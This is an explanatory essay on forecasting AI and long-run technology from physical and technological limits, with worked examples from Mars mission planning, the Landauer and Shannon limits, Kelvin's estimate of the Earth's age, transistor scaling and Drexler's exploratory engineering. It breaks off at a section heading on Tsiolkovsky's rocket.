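# Forecasting AI and Long-Run Technological Change from Physical and Technological Limits

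## What it means to forecast from physical limits

Forecasting from physical limits means using the laws of nature to estimate how well any machine could ever do a task, then comparing that limit with what machines do now. Forecasters treat the gap as a guide to how far the technology might go. Engineers have reasoned this way about rockets and computers. Writers on the far future have extended the method to artificial intelligence (AI), arguing that even a machine far more capable than its designers would have to obey the conservation of energy.

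A *physical limit* is a bound on performance that follows from accepted laws of nature plus stated assumptions. An example is the Landauer limit, the minimum energy needed to erase one bit of information at a given temperature. A *technological limit* holds for one method, material or design, and engineers may escape it by switching to another. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Varieties of Modality* (2012) includes an example of each in its list of uses of the word "cannot". Nothing can travel faster than light, because of a law of nature, and one cannot get from London to New York in less than an hour, because nobody has built planes that fast. A spacecraft in low orbit covers the same distance in about twelve minutes, so the one-hour limit is specific to aeroplanes.

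The basic equation of rocketry contains both sorts of limit:

Δv = v × ln(m₀ / m₁)

Here Δv is the speed a rocket gains in empty space, v is its exhaust speed, m₀ is its mass with propellant aboard, and m₁ is its mass after the burn. The equation follows from the conservation of momentum, so no rocket designer can get around it. The exhaust speed, however, depends on the engine. In a chemical rocket, the energy released by burning caps the exhaust speed, and that cap is a technological limit. If a ship must start at nine times its final mass to gain a given speed, doubling the exhaust speed lets it start at only three times its final mass.

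### Four kinds of claim

Forecasts from limits often conflate four claims that need separate evidence. A *ceiling claim* is that no technology can exceed a given performance. A *possibility claim* is that some technology could reach a given performance, and it is supported by a design or an example in nature. A *headroom claim* is about the size of the gap between present performance and the relevant limit. An *arrival claim* is that people will build a possible technology, and it may or may not include a date. Crewed flight to Mars is a good test case because engineers have studied it for more than seventy years, and all four kinds of claim about it have a long record.

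The physical limit on travel time to Mars is easy to find. Mars comes within about 55 million kilometres of Earth at its closest, and light takes about three minutes to cross that distance, so no ship can make the trip in less time as measured by clocks on Earth. This claim is very firm because it rests only on a law of nature and a measured distance. But it is almost useless to a mission planner, because it doesn't establish whether a crew could get to Mars at all.

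In 1952, Wernher von Braun, the German rocket engineer who worked for the US Army after the Second World War, published a design for a Mars expedition in West Germany. *Humans to Mars* (Portree 2001), a NASA history of fifty years of mission planning, gives its figures: ten ships of 4,000 tons each, a crew of 70, and 950 flights by three-stage ferry rockets to lift the parts into Earth orbit. Each ferry would burn 5,583 tons of nitric acid and alcohol to deliver about 40 tons of cargo, or roughly 140 tons of propellant for every ton in orbit. The case for the design rests on the performance of known propellants and the motions of the planets, not on the speed of light.

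It also rests on what people then believed about Mars. Von Braun planned to land in winged gliders, but the National Space Society notes that people at the time thought the Martian atmosphere was ten times denser than it is. His gliders would have had far less air to support them than he assumed. Yet the wider possibility claim did not depend on this design. By 1968 the aerospace company North American Rockwell had used data from the Mariner 4 probe to design a lander that would slow itself with a heat shield, parachutes and a rocket engine, as *Humans to Mars* recounts. "There are many ways to send humans to Mars," Griffin, Thomas and colleagues write in *A Comparison of Transportation Systems for Human Missions to Mars*. A possibility claim requires only that some technology would work, so one bad design does not refute it, whereas a single machine that beats a supposed ceiling refutes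 the ceiling claim.

The case is weaker on whether the crew would come home healthy, which calculations about propellant cannot settle. At NASA's request, Linck, Crane and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluation of a Human Mission to Mars by 2033*, assessed a 1,100-day flight to Mars orbit and back. They found that researchers had a limited understanding of the health risks, especially of how radiation, low gravity and isolation act together.

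A forecaster cannot tell from a working design alone how much better a later one could be. That also takes a measurement of present performance and a choice of the relevant limit. Von Braun's ships would have coasted to Mars for eight months, about five orders of magnitude (factors of ten) longer than the three-minute limit. No known machine could close most of that gap. The gap between chemical and nuclear engines is far smaller but more useful to an engineer. In the 1960s the American NERVA programme developed an engine that heated hydrogen in a uranium reactor and was expected to do the same work as a chemical engine with less propellant. In December 1967 one of these engines ran on the ground for an hour without trouble.

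This work has not led to a crewed Mars mission. Boeing, in a study for NASA published in January 1968, scheduled a first expedition with nuclear engines for 1985–86 at a total cost of $29 billion. Neither the White House nor Congress supported spending on that scale. A year later Thomas Paine of NASA still told the US vice president that the date of a flight "could be the early 1980s". Portree counts more than 1,000 studies of crewed Mars missions between about 1950 and 2000, and he concludes that politics will shape any real mission at least as much as technology does. Von Braun had separated the question of whether people could reach Mars from the question of when they would go. In 1954, two years after publishing his calculations, he wrote that he was sure people would go, but that it would be "a century or more" before they were ready.

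Elon Musk, the head of the rocket company SpaceX, gave a 50% chance of sending an uncrewed Starship to Mars by the end of 2026, with crewed landings from 2029, according to La Nouvelle Tribune's *Elon Musk prépare le vol le plus important de Starship* (2026). By mid-October 2026 Starship had reached orbit, but Jones (2026), in *SpaceX's Starship just turned 10 years old*, reported that it still had to demonstrate major capabilities before it could fly complete missions to the Moon or Mars. The evidence that bears on Musk's dates consists of test flights, budgets, and decisions that people have yet to make.

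### Grades of possibility

Much of the confusion between these claims comes from the word "possible", which covers several grades of possibility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy defines the widest grade, logical possibility, as a proposition's consistency with the laws of logic. A one-minute trip to Mars is logically possible because the idea contains no contradiction, and many philosophers think the laws of nature could have been different.

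Something is *physically* possible if it is consistent with the actual laws of nature. The one-minute trip is not, but a power station that runs on nuclear fusion is. In *The Beginning of Infinity*, the physicist David Deutsch uses the fusion reactor as his example of a machine that is beyond the technology of the day but that physicists are confident no law forbids.

Something is *feasible with known methods* when engineers could build it using techniques they have already shown to work. The NERVA engine had come close to this by the end of 1967, at least on a test stand. The life-support system for a three-year Mars voyage had not come close by 2019, when Linck and colleagues rated its readiness as low. Feasibility in this sense changes from decade to decade, whereas physical possibility stays the same and only people's knowledge of it changes.

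A feasible project is *economically worthwhile* if it returns more than it costs and more than the same money would return elsewhere. Launching SpaceX's own Starlink communication satellites on Starship may qualify. The company's finance chief told investors that this should earn money from the satellites' first deployment on the rocket's fourteenth flight, La Nouvelle Tribune reported. Linck and colleagues put the added cost of the orbital mission to Mars at $45 billion in 2017 dollars. They calculated that a flat NASA budget would supply about $193 billion for human spaceflight through 2037, against about $184 billion of planned costs. These figures suggest that the United States could afford the mission, but they don't show whether it would be worth the money.

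Calling something *probable* is a claim about evidence, and it usually includes a date. Musk's even odds are an example. A probability can change overnight when a rocket explodes or a parliament votes, even though the physics stays the same.

These grades are not strictly ordered. A technology has to be physically possible before anyone can build it, but it need not be profitable. President Kennedy chose the Moon landing in 1961 because he wanted a dramatic goal that the United States might reach before the Soviet Union, so a forecast based only on whether the landing would be profitable would have been poor.

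### Prediction, projection and scenario

Statements about the future also differ in how much their author commits to. Climate research has the clearest vocabulary for these differences. A *prediction*, or forecast, is an attempt to say what will actually happen. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research, defines a climate prediction as an attempt to estimate how the climate will actually evolve from a particular starting state, usually in terms of probabilities. CPUC's *reference sheet of climate adaptation terms* reproduces the IPCC's wording.

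A *projection* is a statement of what would follow if certain conditions held. Climate projections depend on assumptions about future emissions, and so about social and technological developments that "may or may not be realized", as JRC's *Climate projection* puts it. According to the IPCC's *Definition of Terms Used Within the DDC Pages*, the term can also be used more loosely for any description of the future and the pathway leading to it, and a projection becomes a prediction when someone labels it "most likely".

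A *scenario* is a coherent and plausible description of one possible future, with no claim that it will happen. Modellers often base projections on scenarios, and they use several at once to cover a range of uncertainty.

The budget cases in the 2019 Mars assessment, one flat and one growing by 1.9 percent a year in real terms, are scenarios. Its finding that a crew could leave for Mars orbit in 2037 at the earliest is a projection, because it depends on NASA choosing a mission design and starting development in 2024, and on no more than one crewed flight a year to a planned station near the Moon. If NASA missed the 2024 start, the lack of a 2037 departure would not show that the analysis was wrong. A newspaper headline reading "Astronauts to leave for Mars in 2037" would drop these conditions and turn the projection into a prediction, which is much easier to refute.

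Arguments from physical limits most naturally yield projections: if people keep improving a technology and the physical laws hold, its performance can rise to a certain level but no higher. Readers often mistake these projections for predictions of what will happen.

### Three rival methods

Most technology forecasts do not start from physical limits. Extrapolation starts from a series of past measurements and assumes that whatever drove the series will continue. Rocket payloads, for example, grew steeply in the 1960s. Von Braun wrote in 1965 that a single Saturn V, the rocket built for the Moon landings, would carry twice as much payload as the whole NASA space programme had up to then. Anyone who extended that growth would have found Paine's early 1980s date for Mars reasonable, but the payload figures held no information about what Congress would fund.

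Reference-class forecasting uses the outcomes of similar cases. A thousand Mars studies in fifty years led to no crewed flight, so on that record one more study is weak evidence that a crew will go. The hard part is choosing the reference class. A forecaster who compares a Mars programme with large projects that already had political backing, such as the Moon landings, will be more optimistic than one who compares it with earlier Mars plans, and the data do not determine which comparison is right.

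Expert judgement uses the opinions of people who know the field as evidence. Experts can weigh factors that no equation includes, but outsiders have trouble checking how they did so. Von Braun and Paine both had inside knowledge of rocketry, but their dates for Mars are at least seventy years apart. In practice, forecasters combine methods. Linck and colleagues, for example, used engineering schedules, cost estimates, interviews at NASA, and their own specialists' knowledge of how large projects run into trouble.

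A forecaster who works from limits relies on physical laws, measured constants and design calculations. These require no track record for the technology, so the method can address machines that nobody has built, for which extrapolation has no data and reference classes contain few cases. The method's own evidence cannot show when such machines might be built.

### The dispute

Defenders of the method think it is useful because physics determines where technology can end up, even when nobody knows the path. Eric Drexler, the engineer who popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s, calls this his "First Law": "Physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law" (*Drexler's Law*, Edge). One of his precedents is spaceflight. *Predicting future technologies with Eric Drexler* (Futurismic, 2009) argues that nobody in the early twentieth century had the skills or the metalworking to build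 a large rocket, but engineers understood propulsion and could estimate the strength and weight of an aluminium structure. Those who studied the matter were therefore confident that multistage rockets could reach orbit.

Drexler calls this kind of work exploratory engineering and describes its subject as "the timeless implications of known physical law", in a passage quoted in *My Critique Of Drexler*. He says in the Oxford Martin School's *Don’t count on nanotechnology to find the ‘fix’ for C02 emissions* that the time needed to reach the technologies he has in mind "is unknown". His First Law, that technology *evolves toward* its limits, is bolder because it implies that such technologies will arrive, even though it gives no date. The rocket calculations support only the claim that they are possible.

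Critics reply that the future depends on knowledge nobody has yet. The philosopher Karl Popper argued that no scientific method can predict the growth of knowledge, and Deutsch follows him in treating knowledge as open-ended, as Times Higher Education's *The Beginning of Infinity* observes. But Deutsch also holds, as *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* explains, that people can achieve any physical transformation that the laws of nature do not forbid, "given the right knowledge". Defenders of forecasting from physical limits will stress what the laws allow. Critics will stress the need for the right knowledge, because a forecaster who lacks it cannot tell which of the permitted things people will learn to make, or will want.

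The two sides therefore disagree about how much the missing knowledge could change. If it affects only how and when technology develops, then today's physics already describes the range of possible outcomes. But future discoveries might also revise the laws that forecasters use to derive the limits, so a limit calculated now could be wrong. Discoveries might also change what people try to build, in which case the limit could apply to a technology that nobody pursues.

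## Upper limits: how they are derived and how firm they are

A claimed upper limit is only as firm as the laws and assumptions it starts from. The derivation is often a few lines of algebra and easy to check. The premises are harder to check, because physicists may have missed something relevant and because an author can easily mistake a current engineering practice for a fact about all machines.

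### The cost of erasing a bit

The Landauer limit has unusually few premises. Rolf Landauer, a physicist at IBM, derived it in 1961. A bit of memory is a physical object with two stable states, and erasing it means setting it to 0 whatever it held before. Beforehand it could be in either of two states, and afterwards in only one. Entropy measures how many states a system could be in:

S = k ln W

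Here W is the number of equally likely states and k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10⁻²³ joules per kelvin. Erasure therefore lowers the entropy of the memory from k ln 2 to zero. By the second law of thermodynamics total entropy does not fall, so the surroundings must gain at least k ln 2. Surroundings at absolute temperature T that absorb heat Q gain entropy Q/T, which gives

Q ≥ kT ln 2

At 300 kelvin, roughly room temperature, this comes to about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules per erasure, so one joule is enough for at most about 3.5 × 10²⁰ erasures. The limit applies to the average over many erasures, since a single erasure can use less energy by chance.

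In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd explains the same result through mechanics. The microscopic laws of motion are one-to-one, so two different starting states never lead to the same final state. The information in an erased bit therefore "has to go somewhere". Either the computer has only moved it to another bit, or it has gone into the random motion of molecules as heat. Neither version of the argument depends on silicon, electric charge or any particular circuit, which is why physicists trust it for machines that nobody has designed yet. Experimenters confirmed the principle in 2012, according to *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (Markov, 2014), a computer engineer's review of the many proposed limits on computing.

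The two remaining premises are the temperature and the erasing. Cooling the machine does not lower the minimum total energy if the heat has to go into a warm room. At 4 kelvin an erasure releases 75 times less heat than at 300 kelvin, but a refrigerator then has to pump that heat into the room, and the second law sets a minimum for the work this takes. The erasure and the refrigeration together still require at least kT ln 2, where T is room temperature.

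The second premise leaves a much larger gap. In the 1950s the mathematician John von Neumann speculated that every logical operation must release kT ln 2 of energy as heat. Lloyd notes that this was wrong, because only operations that lose information have to release heat. NOT turns 0 into 1 and 1 into 0, so the output determines the input. AND outputs 1 only if both inputs are 1, so an output of 0 could have come from any of three input pairs, and the information about which one is lost. In 1973 Charles Bennett of IBM showed that a computer could carry out any computation using only reversible operations. One such operation takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. It can compute AND, but it also leaves the first two bits unchanged, so it loses no information. In principle the machine draws energy from a battery for each step and returns it afterwards.

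The Landauer limit caps erasures per joule, not computation per joule, so a computer that erased no bits could in principle avoid it. This has had little practical benefit so far. Markov describes reversible superconducting circuits that ran at 4 kelvin and dissipated less than the limit, but they apparently could not be scaled to a useful size. Real machines also make errors, and correcting an error means discarding the faulty bit, which dissipates at least kT ln 2. Any forecast of how much more efficient AI chips can become therefore depends on an assumption about whether they will erase bits. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, lets users set the limit on hardware efficiency themselves.

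### The ultimate laptop and the accelerating universe

Lloyd published his paper in 2000 to find out what physics allows for a computer of one kilogram and one litre, which he called the "ultimate laptop". He did not ask how anyone would build it. His speed limit comes from quantum mechanics. A system with average energy E needs a time of at least πħ/2E to move from one state to another that an observer could reliably tell apart from it, where ħ is Planck's reduced constant. Flipping a bit is a change of this kind, so a computer can perform at most

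2E / πħ

operations per second. Lloyd then set E to the largest energy a kilogram can supply, its entire mass converted by E = mc², or about 9 × 10¹⁶ joules. The result is 5.4 × 10⁵⁰ operations per second. Dividing the work among more processors does not raise the total, because each of them then has less energy and runs more slowly.

The limit on memory comes from entropy, since a system that can be in N states can store log₂ N bits. Lloyd estimated the maximum for a kilogram in a litre at about 2 × 10³¹ bits, against roughly 10¹⁰ in a laptop of the time. To use all of that memory, the machine would have to turn its matter into radiation at nearly 600 million kelvin. Removing its errors, even at one per ten billion operations, would mean shedding heat at 4 × 10²⁶ watts, about the power output of the Sun. Lloyd assumed that someone could control such a system, but said that no one can. His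 more modest calculation for ordinary matter, with one bit on each atomic nucleus, gives about 10⁴⁰ operations per second.

Lloyd also calculated when computers would reach this limit if their power kept growing at the pace of Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. At that pace, the forty orders of magnitude between the computers of 2000 and the ultimate laptop would take 250 years. (Markov cites the figure as 150 years, which does not match Lloyd's text.) Lloyd thought it "highly unlikely" that the trend would last, and described Moore's law as "a law of human ingenuity, not of nature". The date depends much less on the limit than on the pace of growth. Replacing the ultimate laptop with the ordinary-matter version lowers the limit by a factor of ten billion but brings the date forward by only about sixty years, whereas doubling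 every four years instead of two would delay it by 250.

In *Universal Limits on Computation*, the cosmologists Krauss and Starkman derived a ceiling on computation for any civilisation, whatever the size of its computers. The expansion of the universe is accelerating. If this continues, galaxies beyond a certain distance, called the horizon, recede faster than light, and nothing sent from here can reach them. Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilisation that sends out self-copying machines at nearly the speed of light to convert all the matter they meet into radiation and beam it home. The machines can harvest matter in time only within half the horizon distance, a region with one eighth of the volume inside the horizon. The expansion also stretches the returning radiation, leaving on average one eighth of its energy. The civilisation can therefore collect 1/64 of the energy inside the horizon,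 and a fuller calculation gives about 3.5 × 10⁶⁷ joules.

The second half of the argument converts the available energy into a number of bits. Theory predicts that a universe with such a horizon contains extremely faint radiation, at about 3 × 10⁻³⁰ kelvin, and a computer cannot stay colder than this without continually using energy. Dividing the available energy by kT ln 2 at that temperature gives 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ bits for the whole of the future. Krauss and Starkman concluded that Moore's law could not continue for more than 600 years. This figure can be reconstructed, since 1.35 × 10¹²⁰ is about 2³⁹⁹, and 399 doublings at eighteen months each take just under 600 years.

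This ceiling is less firm than Landauer's. It requires cosmic acceleration to continue forever, and nobody has a tested theory of what causes that acceleration. It also assumes that processing each bit takes kT ln 2 of energy, which need not be true of a reversible computer. In an earlier paper, *Life, The Universe, and Nothing*, Krauss and Starkman found that computing with almost no dissipation could, under certain assumptions, perform an infinite number of computations with finite energy. But they argued that a conscious being must observe the world and, because its memory is finite, erase some of what it remembers, and that both release heat. This argument is reasonable for minds, but it does not establish the limit for every possible calculation.

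Markov judges both ceilings "too loose to obstruct the performance of practical computers". He contrasts them with the industry consensus in 2014 that Moore's law would end in another 10 to 20 years for technological and economic reasons.

### A ceiling that engineers nearly reached

Communications engineering has an example of a limit that was both firm and tight. In 1948 Claude Shannon, a mathematician at Bell Laboratories, asked how fast one can send information through a noisy channel such as a telephone line or a radio link. For a channel with bandwidth B, signal power S and random noise of power N, he found a maximum rate, the channel capacity:

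C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

A channel one megahertz wide whose signal is fifteen times stronger than the noise can carry up to four million bits per second. Shannon proved that below this rate a sender can make the chance of error as small as desired by encoding messages in long blocks with suitable redundancy, and that no method can do so above it.

Shannon's proof set an upper limit on the rate of reliable communication and showed that codes can approach it, but it didn't provide a practical design. Shannon considered codes chosen at random and showed that, for long enough blocks, their average error rate is very low. At least one code must do as well as the average, so good codes exist. But a receiver using a randomly chosen code must in general compare the received signal with every possible message, and there are 2⁵⁰⁰ of these if each block carries 500 bits of message.

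Engineers needed 45 years to find codes that were both good and easy to decode. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, which came within about 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, meaning a transmitter needed roughly 17 percent more power than the theoretical minimum. In 2001 Sae-Young Chung and colleagues designed another type of code with a theoretical gap of 0.0045 decibels, or about 0.1 percent, for extremely long blocks. Robert Gallager had invented that type in the early 1960s, but computers were then too weak to use it. A reader of Shannon in 1950 could have known how far codes would eventually improve, but not how long that would take.

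The formula still holds, but mobile networks no longer fit the assumption that there is only one channel. They use several antennas at each end, which in effect create several channels, so they can send more data than a single channel of the same bandwidth could carry.

### Kelvin's Earth and Bickerton's rocket

In 1862 the physicist William Thomson, later Lord Kelvin, used the flow of heat to limit the age of the Earth. He assumed that the planet began as a uniformly hot body at about 3,900 °C and had been cooling ever since by conduction, with no source of heat inside. In such a body the temperature rises steeply with depth just below the surface at first and more gently as time passes. The age follows from the gradient:

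t = T₀² / (πκG²)

T₀ is the starting temperature, G is the rise in temperature with depth, and κ measures how readily heat spreads through rock. Miners had found that the temperature rises by about 36 °C per kilometre. With a κ of about 1.2 square millimetres per second, the Earth's estimated age is nearly 100 million years. Kelvin gave a range of 20 to 400 million years to allow for uncertainty in his figures, and by 1897 he had narrowed it to between 20 and 40 million. Geologists now put the age at about 4.5 billion years.

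Kelvin's algebra and the law of heat conduction were correct, but in 1862 nobody knew about radioactivity. Henri Becquerel discovered it in 1896, and within a few years it was clear that radioactive elements in rock generate heat. Kelvin's model also had a fault that could be found without new physics. In 1895 John Perry, an engineer who had once been his assistant, pointed out that heat might move through the deep interior much more easily than through the crust. Heat from below would then keep the outer layer warm and the gradient steep for far longer, and the Earth could be billions of years old. Later geophysicists concluded that Perry's objection was more important than the missing radioactive heat. In Kelvin's rigid Earth, only the outermost hundred kilometres or so would have cooled appreciably in 100 million years, so adding radioactive heat to that model changes the answer very little.

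Kelvin's range of 20 to 400 million years covered the uncertainty in his measurements but not the chance that his model was wrong, which was the source of the error. He came closer to admitting such a possibility in an article of the same year on how long the Sun could keep shining, where he made an exception for energy sources not yet known. One such source, nuclear fusion, turned out to power the Sun.

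The case against a Moon rocket failed for a simpler reason. In 1926 Alexander Bickerton, a chemist who had taught the physicist Ernest Rutherford in New Zealand, dismissed the idea of shooting at the Moon as basically impossible. He compared the energy a gram of matter needs to escape the Earth with the energy in a gram of explosive. Nine years later, Kickshaws made the same argument in *Random Notes*, a New Zealand newspaper column. Escape takes a speed of about seven miles (11.2 kilometres) a second, which requires about 15,000 calories per gram, and dynamite supplies only 1,500. "Even if dynamite had nothing to propel but itself", Kickshaws argued, it would fall short by a factor of ten.

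Both numbers are right. A gram moving at 11.2 kilometres a second has a kinetic energy of about 63 kilojoules, which is 15,000 calories. The mistake is to assume that the explosive must escape along with the projectile. A rocket throws its fuel away as it goes, so most of the fuel never gets far from the Earth, and many grams of it can give their energy to one gram of payload. If all the energy in a propellant as weak as dynamite went into its exhaust, the gas would leave at about 3.5 kilometres a second. By the rocket equation, a rocket that has to gain 11.2 kilometres a second must then start at about 24 times its final mass, before any allowance for gravity and air resistance. Such a rocket is expensive but possible. The Saturn V, with better propellants and three stages, weighed more than 60 tonnes at lift-off for every tonne it sent towards the Moon.

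Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published the rocket equation in 1903, so this correction was available more than twenty years before Bickerton wrote. Kickshaws was more cautious than the argument deserved, and allowed that "something new in rockets" might provide a way. Bickerton's result is true of an explosive that has to carry itself, but he mistakenly applied it to every possible vehicle. A cannon shell with a dynamite charge of its own weight would never reach the Moon.

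### Predicted ends of transistor scaling

Chip engineers have often predicted the end of miniaturisation, so their forecasts are a useful test of technological limits. In 2000, James Meindl, an electrical engineer at the Georgia Institute of Technology, and Jeffrey Davis described how such limits relate to physical ones. SpaceRef's *A map for the future* reports that they found a fundamental limit on the energy of switching that depends only on the absolute temperature. They derived it in two ways, from the energy of a distinguishable switch and from the energy of sending the resulting signal along a channel. (With thermal noise and unlimited bandwidth, Shannon's formula gives the same minimum energy for carrying a bit, kT ln 2.) Particular devices, circuits and whole systems have a hierarchy of tighter limits above this one. These are "much less absolute" because each depends on assumptions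 about how engineers build things.

In *Fundamental Limitations in Microelectronics*, Hoeneisen and Mead (1972) made an early and careful estimate of how small the standard transistor could become. In this transistor, the voltage on a metal or silicon gate controls the current in a silicon channel beneath it, and a thin layer of silicon dioxide insulates the gate from the channel. Two failures set the minimum size. If the channel is too short, the electrically depleted regions around its two ends meet, and current flows regardless of the gate voltage. Engineers can shrink those regions by adding more impurity atoms to the silicon, but the gate then needs a stronger electric field to switch the channel on, and a strong enough field destroys the oxide. Hoeneisen and Mead also put the oxide's minimum thickness at about 5 nanometres, because electrons would tunnel through a thinner layer.

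The shortest workable channel was 0.24 micrometres for a two-volt circuit and about 0.15 micrometres at the lowest usable voltage. The smallest transistors at the time were about ten times larger. Hoeneisen and Mead envisaged chips with 10 to 100 million transistors per square centimetre, about a thousand times more per chip than in 1972, and estimated that the industry would reach that limit within a decade if growth continued at the same rate.

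Transistors kept shrinking past the limits that Hoeneisen and Mead had calculated. By 2014, as Markov describes, manufacturers were packing billions of them into a few square centimetres, and the effective thickness of the gate insulation had fallen to about half a nanometre. Hoeneisen and Mead's physics was sound, but they had considered only flat transistors made of silicon and silicon dioxide, and they stressed that theirs were not the ultimate limits of microelectronics. Engineers later replaced the oxide with materials that give the gate the same control through a thicker layer, which leaks less. They also turned the channel into a raised fin with the gate wrapped around three sides, which controls a short channel better. Designers could then use several fins per transistor, which continued the trend for several more generations.

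Nobody could have listed these inventions in 1972. SpaceNews reported Meindl making the same point about the obstacles that the industry's planners called a "red brick wall". He said they looked serious, but that the industry had always depended on "clever inventions that couldn't be predicted". The record gives some reason to expect more such inventions, but it does not show that any particular obstacle can be overcome.

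The limit on processor clock speed did hold. The industry's roadmap had forecast 10 gigahertz by the 45-nanometre generation, but actual processors ran at 3 to 4. For decades engineers had lowered the voltage each time they shrank the transistor, which kept the power per square centimetre constant. Around 2004 they had to stop, because transistors need a minimum voltage to switch reliably without leaking, and faster chips became too hot to cool. Intel abandoned a 4-gigahertz processor that year. The industry turned to putting several slower processors on one chip, which restored some growth in total performance but did not make a single sequence of steps run faster. Unlike most claimed ceilings, which were too low, the roadmap's forecast was too high, because it relied on solutions that nobody had developed.

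Whether scaling has "ended" therefore depends on the measure. An essay in the magazine Asterisk, written when the newest chips were labelled 3 nanometres, reported that clock speeds had been flat since 2004 and that the cost per transistor had stopped falling in 2011, though the number of transistors on the best chips was still growing exponentially. It predicted that transistors would stop shrinking in less than a decade. By one estimate, random heat would switch silicon gates on and off if they were shorter than 4 to 5 nanometres, a size the author expected the industry to reach by about 2030. But that minimum depends on the material, and stacking transistors in layers fits more on a chip without making them smaller.

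Transistors are still shrinking in 2026, but slowly. TSMC, the largest contract chip manufacturer, began volume production of a generation labelled 2 nanometres at the end of 2025. Its gate surrounds the channel on all sides, a further step from the fin. The label is a product name, and the gates are considerably longer than 2 nanometres, so the limit of 4 to 5 nanometres remains untested in mass production. Each generation also increases density by much less than the doubling Moore's law requires. The consensus forecast of 2014 put the end of the trend between 2024 and 2034, which so far looks more accurate than most earlier forecasts.

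### Checking a claimed ceiling

The limit on how finely lamps and lenses can print circuits is a good one to practise checking, because it comes from textbook physics and yet manufacturers have gone far past it. Light is a wave, so a lens cannot focus it to a point. The smallest detail a lens can print is about half the wavelength divided by the numerical aperture, a measure of how wide a cone of light the lens collects. For light of 193 nanometres and a numerical aperture of 1.4, that is about 69 nanometres. A reader can ask four questions about this figure, or about any other.

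1. *Which law does it rest on?* In this case it is the wave nature of light, about which there is no serious doubt. If the author can name no law, as with an assumed minimum price for solar panels, the figure isn't a physical limit at all.
2. *What else has to be true?* The calculation assumes light of a given wavelength, a given lens, and a stencil, called a mask, that looks like the pattern it prints.
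3. *Which of those assumptions could a designer change?* All of them, as it turned out. Markov describes how engineers distorted the masks so that the blurred image came out in the right shape, and lit them from chosen angles. With these methods the 193-nanometre laser served for generations labelled from 45 down to 14 nanometres. Manufacturers have since moved to extreme ultraviolet light with a far shorter wavelength, which required mirrors in place of lenses.
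4. *How far is present practice from the figure?* If the gap is enormous, as with the ultimate laptop, the ceiling will not affect anyone's plans. If it is small, designers have a strong reason to look again at the third question.

Few ceilings do well on all four. Markov found one that does in a 1988 paper by the computer scientist David Fisher on computers that divide a task among many processors. Signals travel at a finite speed and each processor takes up space, so adding processors makes messages travel further. A task that takes T steps on one processor therefore needs a number of steps that grows at least as fast as the cube root of T, even with unlimited processors, if they are laid out on a flat surface. The flat surface is the only assumption a designer can change, and only by stacking the processors in three dimensions. That replaces the cube root with the fourth root, so the minimum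 for a task of a trillion steps falls from on the order of ten thousand steps to a thousand, leaving aside constant factors.

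## Exploratory engineering: showing what could be built

An upper limit doesn't guarantee that any machine can come near it. To support a claim that something can be built, someone has to describe a particular machine and show that it would work. If nobody has the tools to build it yet, the only evidence is a design and calculations, with no prototype to expose mistakes. Eric Drexler's exploratory engineering is a set of rules for making such designs trustworthy.

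### Drexler's method

Exploratory engineering uses design to understand what future factories could produce, while ordinary engineering uses it to make a product, according to *Exploratory Engineering* on LessWrong's wiki. In an appendix to *Nanosystems*, his 1992 technical book on machines with precisely arranged atoms, Drexler explained his rules for exploratory engineering, which he also called "theoretical applied science".

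He began by restricting designers to laws and data that scientists have already tested well. The rule, which Phoenix quotes in *Science vs. engineering vs. theoretical applied nanotechnology*, excludes every device that would break the second law of thermodynamics or need a material stronger than those that accepted physical models describe. The limit on materials may exclude devices that are physically possible, since a stronger material might exist, but the designer cannot count on it.

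Among the remaining designs, the exploratory engineer picks one that is easy to analyse, even if another would probably perform better. The computer in *Nanosystems*, for example, has gates made of tiny rods that slide and block one another. Rintamaki (2024), in *A Technical Review Of Nanosystems*, explains that Drexler was wary of electronics at that scale because quantum effects make it hard to model. Each mechanical gate would take about 0.1 nanoseconds to switch, whereas modern transistors take picoseconds, so Drexler gave up speed for a machine he could analyse. He estimated that each switch would release less than 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, under a thousandth of what modern gates release. That is below the Landauer limit at room temperature, so the estimate can hold only for operations that erase no information.

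Exploratory engineers cannot test their designs, so they rely on wide margins for error, using pessimistic values for quantities such as strength and friction. Bridge builders also allow for heavier loads than anyone expects, but they can inspect the bridge too. Drexler preferred rejecting some workable designs to accepting one that would not work. Rintamaki notes that Drexler cut the performance by a factor of three in his calculations for a factory, as a margin for error.

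Exploratory engineering gives a lower bound on performance. If a deliberately cautious design reaches a certain performance, the best possible machine does at least as well. Drexler described his aim as finding "lower bounds to the performance achievable with physically possible classes of devices". He never claimed that his mechanical computer would be the fastest, so the speed of modern transistors is no objection to it.

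### Inquiry and design

Drexler thinks people misjudge this kind of work when they treat it as science. Farnam Street's *The Difference Between Science And Engineering* reprints his argument from his 2013 book, *Radical Abundance*. Scientists look for the one correct theory, so when several compete, all but one must be wrong. Engineers look for any design that works, so having several good candidates helps them. One failed prediction can disprove a theory that has passed every earlier test, but one working design can vindicate an engineering idea after many failures. Scientists also value precise predictions because these expose errors, while engineers try to leave room for error.

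A scientist and an engineer can therefore disagree about whether the same gap in knowledge matters. In the 1950s nobody could predict the turbulence inside a rocket engine in detail, but engineers could still cool the nozzle well enough to stop it melting. The evidence for an exploratory design is weaker than it was for those engines, however, because nobody has built the design and shown that it works.

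In *Theoretical Applied Science* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo compared exploratory engineering to theoretical computer science, whose practitioners establish what is easy, hard or impossible to compute and leave others to build things. He stressed that such work shows what can happen, not what will. He excluded anything that needs new science, such as wormhole designs, because the physics is too new, and good long-range weather forecasts, because they would need a theory that nobody has. He also proposed "exploratory business plans", which estimate costs and cash flow for projects that nobody can start yet, such as a gold mine on Mars. He hoped these would show which possible technologies were likely to be profitable.

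Szabo argued that Drexler's nanotechnology needs no new discoveries because it rests on mature physics and chemistry. But his own weather example shows why knowing the laws may not be enough to work out what they imply for a complicated system. Physicists have known the equations for moving air since the nineteenth century, yet long-range forecasts still fail because small errors in the starting measurements grow over time.

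### Tsiolkovsky's rocket

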